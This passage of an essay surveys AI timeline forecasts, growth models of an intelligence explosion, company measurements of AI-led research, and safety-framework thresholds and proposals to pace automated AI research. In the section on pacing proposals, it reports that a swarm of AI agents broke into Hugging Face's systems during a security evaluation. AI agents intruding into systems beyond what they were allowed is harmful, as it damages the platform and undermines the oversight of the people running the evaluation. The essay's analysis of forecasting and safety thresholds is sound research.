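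Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, used "high-level machine intelligence" as one target, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. This definition includes the cause of Vinge's singularity but none of the consequences that were supposed to follow. High-level machine intelligence may also arrive after an intelligence explosion has begun, since an explosion needs machines that are good at AI research but not ones that can wire a house. Their other target, full automation of labour, arrives when machines could take over every occupation. It has the same two problems, and it encourages respondents to think about jobs and employers as well as abilities.

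The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts and other forecasters, excludes physical work from its definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Since nobody will test every occupation, the survey counts AGI as having arrived once more than half the panel agrees that it has.

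A forecast of how panellists will answer is easy to misread. In an earlier round, LEAP's organisers asked what share of panellists would choose "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average expert answered 23%. The organisers first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The organisers changed the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion beneath *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

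The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, chose to forecast milestones closer to the supposed runaway. One is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The group first estimated its arrival from METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they did not know what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

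They came to prefer "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They subtract one from the factor, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. After two doublings it is 2, so they work three times as fast. Uplift is closer to what they want to forecast, but it relies on estimates of how much slower the engineers would be without AI. The end point still depends on which of two options a company would prefer, and the company may never have to choose.

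Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored problems, are the fastest way to settle disputes but the least directly related to the singularity. They can also be very small. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the hard part of one coding benchmark contained 15 problems, so solving one more raised a model's score by nearly seven points.

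Some forecasters give a date for AGI without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades the report's predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) objected in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the new prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody can tell how Benaich will grade it.

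### The prediction that stays twenty years away

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the indifferent AI with the detonator, and Kaj Sotala later tested Platt's complaint about AI enthusiasts more systematically. "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To", published in 2012, drew on a database of past predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. More than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave much the same answers, and recent predictions resembled the ones that had already failed. Vinge's prediction fits the pattern, since the middle of his range was about 25 years away when he gave it.

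Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it. Their own explanation was that experts develop good judgement when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts, whereas people who predict human-level AI get almost no quick feedback and can do little to break the problem down.

These findings are a reason to give little weight to any one person's date, even an expert's. They cannot show that the next twenty-year forecast is wrong, because a correct forecast would look the same as the wrong ones when it was made. The sample is also skewed, since researchers who think human-level AI is centuries away have little reason to publish a date.

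### Asking thousands of researchers

Surveys partly avoid that problem by questioning researchers who never volunteered a prediction. Grace and colleagues contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part in autumn 2023. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey.

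The combined forecast for full automation of labour was 2116, nearly seventy years later than for high-level machine intelligence. This is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. Before giving their forecasts, the people asked about labour had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and perhaps thinking about particular jobs made full automation seem more remote. Some may also have pictured employers actually replacing everybody, despite the instructions.

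A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by certain years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to get the published date of 2047.

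The date also depends on the statistical method. Each person gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, so the analysts had to fit a full curve to each set and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. For example, if three people are certain of 2030, 2040 and 2140, the average of their dates is 2070, but the average of their probability curves passes 50% in 2040.

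Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took their survey, which is normal for a survey of this size. In a similar 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had published less influential research by one common measure. Grace and colleagues' survey may therefore underrepresent people inside the leading companies, who see new systems first.

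Grace and colleagues also asked about 300 respondents to assess the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this intelligence explosion argument an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. In response to other questions, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%.

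The typical researcher thus took the explosion seriously without expecting it to be sudden. These answers barely changed between 2016 and 2023, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between the last two surveys alone. ChatGPT may have changed researchers' minds about how soon machines would match people without giving them evidence about how such machines would affect the pace of research. The 13-year shift also looks odd because the dates for 32 specific tasks moved closer by an average of only one year over the same period, so researchers revised their forecast for a remote, abstract event far more than their forecasts for tasks they could picture.

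### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

LEAP was designed to produce forecasts that people can score soon. Its panel includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events. LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most of the panel's forecasts were far more modest than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

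In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming it would, the expert's middle estimate for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters said 2047.

The LEAP question closest to the singularity uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans, to which Vinge had compared the singularity, at level 10. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer, superforecasters by about twice as much as experts.

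The AI Futures Project expects all this much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028.

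Different definitions can't explain the two-decade gap between these forecasts and LEAP's, because outperforming the top experts is harder than outperforming the 90th-percentile professional. Timing explains part of the gap. The biggest influence on the November forecast was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which attributed most of the company's speed-up to AI. The LEAP panel could not have known about this assessment in May. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had hardly changed. Their most aggressive model at the time gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's assessment three months later.

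The forecasters were right to respond to evidence, but a forecast that changes this much because of one report could change back just as quickly. They subtitled the post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", although they mainly forecast the arrival of the researcher. The explosion depends on what that researcher can then achieve.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule for correcting their forecasts is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

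| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
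| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standard | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054; Todd: 7% chance by end of 2027 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster missed by more. On the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed in December 2025. (The problems change from quarter to quarter, which may be why Todd's figure is higher.)

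The largest error was in mathematics, where the median date from the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 28 years too late. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need new insight.

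Todd gives two further reasons why the forecasts were too slow. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether this would last, so the forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems stuck near zero can later climb very quickly.

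Progress did not outpace every forecast. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by this point. Even *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, predicted only somewhat faster progress than occurred on most measures.

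The scorecard has some weaknesses. Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were Todd's own. Eighteen months of fast progress also make anyone who habitually predicts early arrival look better, whether or not they have good reasons. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the "loudest" public predictions, gives a different impression. By September it had counted one hit and four misses among the five predictions it considered settled, and all four misses were too optimistic, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two records are compatible, because famous people's boldest claims can be too early while the median forecast is too late. Todd's evidence is better on the narrower question of how careful forecasters did on measurable targets, and most of the errors are too large to blame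 on the choice of examples.

### What the dates changed

Forecasts have become material for advocacy. Bostrom and Müller surveyed the hundred most cited people in AI for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, and told them in the invitation that the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. Lifland and colleagues argued from their 2027 date that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development. Expectations also shape the questions forecasters are asked. The Forecasting Research Institute designed one round of LEAP around the theory that AI which improves AI would cause an explosion of capabilities.

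It is much harder to show that a published date made anybody act differently. In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It based the request on an expectation, saying that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, but it gave no date and said that the resulting acceleration was hard to predict. In September Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* attributed the wider change of mood to a series of incidents and to new warnings from researchers, and incidents probably do persuade more people than probabilistic forecasts.

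Predicted dates may also speed up AI development. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe AI will transform society feel pressure to develop it first. A near date would presumably add to that pressure. But companies that earn tens of billions of dollars from AI have enough reason to hurry without a forecast, so the effect of the dates is hard to isolate.

### From benchmarks to the singularity

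Todd's results weaken the case for distant dates. Researchers whose forecasts for mathematics were off by 28 years may be similarly wrong about high-level machine intelligence, so the expert view of 2047 or 2050 is likely to move. The results give less support to any particular early date, because extending the trend in FrontierMath scores required only that the trend continue, whereas a forecast of an intelligence explosion requires progress to speed itself up.

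AI went from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath in about nine months, while output and employment changed little. A machine can therefore pass a very hard test without the wider changes people had associated with it. Most forecasters correctly predicted the slow economic change but failed to predict the fast progress on benchmarks, which suggests that skill at forecasting one kind of question doesn't fully carry over to another.

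Alexander (2026) raises the same problem for AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. These systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but researchers don't yet know how much worse they do on less ordinary ones, including conditional questions about what would follow if some event took place. Forecasts of the singularity have this form: if machines come to outperform people at research, progress will explode. Nobody has a track record on that question, because the condition has not yet been met.

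## The intelligence explosion as an equation, a measurement and a safety threshold

We can examine the argument that an intelligence explosion would follow once machines outperform people at research, even though nobody has yet seen what happens then. Good presented it as an inference, and his definition of an ultraintelligent machine supports the first step, that such a machine could design a better one.

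The inference to an explosion needs several more premises, none of which follows from Good's definition. Each improved machine must be able to produce another improvement, an assumption that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds implicit in Good's text. The gains must not shrink too fast from one machine to the next, each round must not take too long, and there must be plenty of room for improvement above human intelligence.

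### Where the argument can fail

The size of the gains is the easiest premise to doubt. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that a machine could improve itself forever and still stay below a fixed limit. If it starts with an intelligence of 1, its first redesign adds 0.5, and every later redesign adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence approaches 2 but never reaches it. Walsh, an AI researcher, thought that most AI systems had followed this pattern, with easy gains at first and great difficulty afterwards.

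Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved their learning algorithms, which people still had to refine by hand. That evidence is weaker now. Even a sceptic, Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train its own underlying language model.

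Klainerman, a mathematician, replies that improving components under human direction is very different from creating a process that sustains itself. The essay compares AI with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts of a cell, but reactions that work in isolation can fail when other compounds are present, and nobody has assembled a living cell. This is a fair warning against assuming that better components will add up to a self-sustaining process. But an AI company, unlike chemists trying to create life, starts with a research process that already works and can replace the people in it one task at a time.

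In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked what exactly would explode. Like Vinge, he distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. If a whole virtual world and its inhabitants ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice no difference unless they looked outside.

Hutter also considered whether intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy exists and no amount of intelligence can beat it. Chess has one too, though computing it is not feasible. Hutter had helped develop a formal measure of intelligence that averages an agent's expected performance over all the environments it might meet and gives a score between zero and one. An explosion to infinity is impossible on that scale, but this doesn't establish how far below the maximum people are. Hutter doubted that they were close to it but couldn't rule it out.

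Walsh still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to do much of the programming "painfully ourselves".

### A growth equation

Whether the gains shrink too fast is a question about quantities, and researchers have tried to answer it by borrowing an equation from economics:

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

Here A is some measure of AI capability and dA/dt is its growth rate. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r determines how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth.

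If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles its rate of growth. Capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with money at compound interest, and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote, but never crosses it. Mathematicians also call this a singularity, but they are describing the shape of the curve, not whether people can foresee what comes next.

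Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.7 a year. With r = 1, capability doubles about once a year. With r = 1.2, capability approaches infinity at 1/(k(r − 1)) = 1/(0.7 × 0.2), or about 7.1 years.

| Years elapsed | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 33 | 412 |
| 6 | 21 | 67 | 9,537 |
| 7 | 30 | 134 | about 312 million |

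After one year the three curves are almost identical, too close to distinguish with today's rough measures of AI capability. Six years later they show very different levels of capability.

Few people who use such equations expect anything to become infinite. Ord compares them with exponential models of a growing population, which fit well until food or space runs out. If a curve with r above 1 fits for long enough, capability could rise by many orders of magnitude before something stops it.

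The value of r depends on a contest between two effects. Ord starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 1.41 times as much. The exponent β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. With a fixed number of human researchers, A has an exponent below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

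AI changes the result because it can supply the labour. If A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power, and C is the amount of computing power devoted to research, then the labour available is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ(CA)<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup> = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

If C stays constant, δC<sup>λ</sup> is the constant k from the first equation, and r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore has an asymptote if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers matter more than the growing difficulty of the problems. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, for example, doubling A doubles the AI workforce and multiplies its output by 1.41, but the problems also get harder, which divides the percentage growth rate by 1.23. That rate therefore rises by about 15% with each doubling, and r is 1.2, as in the last column of the table.

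Ord acknowledges that A measures efficiency in this derivation, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. It might still serve as a lower bound, since AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Nobody has yet properly modelled the explosion in intelligence that Good described.

### Estimating the feedback

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) tried to estimate which effect is stronger. They compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the research effort behind it had grown, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They found that software had probably improved faster. In their model, this implies that AI able to do all the research would make progress accelerate, even if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

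Eth and Davidson identified two main obstacles: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new system could take months. They thought more efficient algorithms might gradually shorten both the experiments and the training runs.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) turned the idea into a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They imagined a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's computing power stays constant, and it never pauses to check safety or legal risk. They estimated a chance of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

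They also use the letter r, but define it as λα/β, where α reflects how much research depends on thinking rather than on computing power for experiments. Growth still accelerates when r is above 1. Their median r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. This implies slower acceleration than the 1.2 in the table, because it translates into an exponent of at most about 1.17.

The range matters more than the median because values at the bottom of it mean that progress slows down after an initial jump. The historical figures also come from years when people did the research and had more computing power every year. Davidson and Houlden had to adjust them by judgement for a world where AI does the research and computing power stays fixed. They also guessed that software could improve by between six and sixteen factors of ten before reaching its limits. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation,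 and it deserves no more confidence than that. It is useful because it shows that an explosion could be large without being sudden or endless.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. A company trains a model, uses it to help develop the next one, and then trains that. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether an asymptote is possible.

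Suppose the first round takes six months and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months in total, so infinitely many fit into one year. Capability passes every finite level by the end of that year, even if each round adds only the same small amount. If every round takes six months instead, only 20 fit into a decade, so capability is still finite on every date even if it doubles or squares each time.

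Ray Solomonoff, one of the first AI researchers, used the halving series in 1985 to describe computers that design faster computers. Hutter quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky that ends, "Six months - three months - 1.5 months ... Singularity."

Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to an infinite one. Steadily shorter generations are not enough. If they take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no asymptote no matter how large the gains are.

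Capability can outgrow every exponential curve without ever becoming infinite, although in the simple equation anything faster than exponential has an asymptote. This would happen in a system whose capability starts at 2 and squares every six months, growing to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within two years. In continuous models such growth occurs only in a narrow range of cases. Once Ord takes the rounds into account, it becomes the normal result when the gains grow faster than capability.

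Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model may take seconds, but improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. The quick improvements would probably run out if the slow ones stopped. Ord therefore sketches an explosion in which growth first speeds up as AI takes over the work and generations get shorter, then settles into a much faster exponential, and finally levels off.

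An intelligence explosion could be dangerous even without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast, every year would bring a decade of progress, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the usual time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates this by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. Three months would have passed between the launch of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

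MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a decade is likely because they estimate that the total research effort of AI systems is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. But effort is only the L in Jones's equation, and the progress it produces depends on how much harder the problems become. They also expect mathematics to advance much faster than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development.

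Ord's results suggest that an intelligence explosion would be hard to spot early. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would not produce an asymptote. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because it can speed up or slow down afterwards.

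The choice of scale can also make a finite improvement look like an explosion. When a system stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks, its average time between failures becomes infinite, though its success rate has only reached 100%. Ord warns that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. Hutter had made a similar point about chess, where a program approaching perfect play can appear to explode if its score is suitably rescaled.

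### Who does the work at Anthropic

Companies have begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. The company also proposed measuring how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its computing power, and said that it planned to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its internal risk teams have.

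The increase over six months is striking, but the figure measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If the remaining three quarters of the work takes people as long as before, and nothing can proceed without it, the company may gain little speed. Leading is also hard to define in a field where a person may choose the question and a model may choose everything after that.

The figures on code are larger and harder to interpret. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In an October securities filing reported by Infobae, the company said that Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% in September, and that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

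A 45-fold increase in code can produce a much smaller increase in progress. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. The time spent on other work also limits the gain. If writing code takes half of a project's time, an AI that reduced that time to zero would only double the project's speed.

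Anthropic's conclusions were more modest than the code figures suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of that work.

Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much staff productivity must rise to double Anthropic's overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that this would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose title refers to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, interprets this as a gain of about 40 times and argues that about five times would be enough. Depending on which estimate is right, the same staff survey could mean that a doubling is far off or that it has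 nearly arrived.

Outside evaluators can help only if they can publish what they find. METR disclosed that when it assessed Anthropic in November, the company explained its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation is plausible, and the difficulty is a lasting one, because detailed evidence of how a company speeds up its research also shows other developers how to do the same.

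### Choosing the experiments

If AI writes most of the code, progress depends more on the judgement of whoever decides what to try next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

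Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, studied this skill more thoroughly and outside the big companies. They built eight new research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tested model could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second model, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100, a widely used AI chip, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

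Each model's score compares its use of computing time with an expert's. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a certain result and a model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have since doubled about every three months.

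A different measure of the same runs shows no such acceleration. The quality of the models' final results, compared with the expert's, has doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Models are therefore reaching expert-level results much sooner, while their final results improve at a steadier rate. Whether these data suggest an intelligence explosion depends on the measure.

Klainerman doubts that a process of optimisation could produce new concepts, and asks what a machine would have to optimise to discover calculus or evolution. TasteVal offers some support for him. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none contained a structural component that was missing from the existing literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so the tasks may not have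 required invention.

Each task had a clearer and faster way of scoring results than most research does. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' scores fell by roughly half, but the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The study did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

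Jaffe and Sherburn then put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The probability that better choice of experiments could by itself keep progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They present this as a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. It assumes that a trend from single-chip experiments also holds for the far larger experiments that AI companies run, many of them in parallel.

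### Thresholds in company rules

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and what they will do if they find any. Jaffe and Sherburn note that these frameworks treat automated AI research as an important ability to track. Staff must therefore now check for the loop that Good described in 1965.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

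Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, set its lower threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration that fit roughly two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had separate levels for speed and autonomy. The first applied when AI had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Both companies issued new versions in 2026.

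These thresholds don't require anyone to estimate r or prove that an asymptote is coming, which Ord found impossible to do from local measurements. The companies defined them as a multiple of the ordinary speed or as a job that a model can do. A large multiple is dangerous whether or not it leads to a runaway.

However, measuring speed gives a late warning. In the halving example, where the rounds take 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months, the fourth round is the first to take less than a fifth of the original time. It ends after 11.25 months, with less than a month of the series left, so a rule that requires several months of confirmation would not take effect before the series ends. Real rounds won't keep shrinking like this forever, but the example shows why OpenAI's alternative test, which is based on what a model can do, may be the more useful half of its rule.

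The baselines also differ. Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to research without it, METR compared the company with itself a year earlier, and the 2025 policy compared a year of progress with the average from 2018 to 2024. All three comparisons concern a doubling, but a company could reach one well before the others. The company also makes the first judgement about its own position and has a strong commercial interest in the answer.

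### Proposals to pace the loop

During 2026 the idea moved from company rules to requests for public rules. In a June post quoted by The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic wanted a slowdown or temporary pause to be possible, so that society and alignment research could catch up. Fortune described the post as a call for an industry-wide pause, which goes further than the quoted passage. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July similarly asked for the means to control the speed of automated AI research, not for an immediate stop.

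Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), the essay argues for slowing down because recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and because a swarm of AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during one of OpenAI's security evaluations. Only the first reason depends on Good's loop, so someone who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion could still worry about the second.

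In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier AI companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

In Ord's terms, this wait would set a minimum generation time of 60 days between such models. About six rounds would fit into a year, and a vertical asymptote would be impossible for any company that obeys. Growth could still be very fast. If each round doubled capability, six rounds would multiply it by 64. The wait would mainly give people a chance to examine each model before it influences the next one. Ord makes a milder suggestion, that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

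Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. The suspicion is reasonable when the proposal comes from a market leader, though a compulsory wait would bind the companies with the strongest models first. Klainerman objects to the alarm itself, and fears a moralising movement that would demand a halt to AI research because of a process nobody has demonstrated. MIRI, by contrast, wants a much longer halt than anything proposed by Amodei, who opposes a general pause.

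The dispute with Klainerman is partly about how much evidence a precaution needs. Klainerman leaves it to those who predict an explosion to explain how one could happen. Supporters of pacing can answer that the mechanism might become clear only once an explosion had begun, when there would be little time to write rules. That answer is a stronger argument for preparing ways to slow down than for actually slowing down, and most of the 2026 proposals are for such preparation.

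## Scenario writing as a research method

A growth equation leaves out what governments, rival companies and worried employees would do as AI research sped up. Some researchers try to work this out by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories about one possible future, written to help people think or plan.

Scenario writing is a surprising choice for a field that had worked hard to distance itself from stories. In 2010, Yudkowsky and his colleagues contrasted their analysis with storytelling. But their argument about goals and resources included no dates or people, so an official who accepted every step would still not know what might happen first or when to act.

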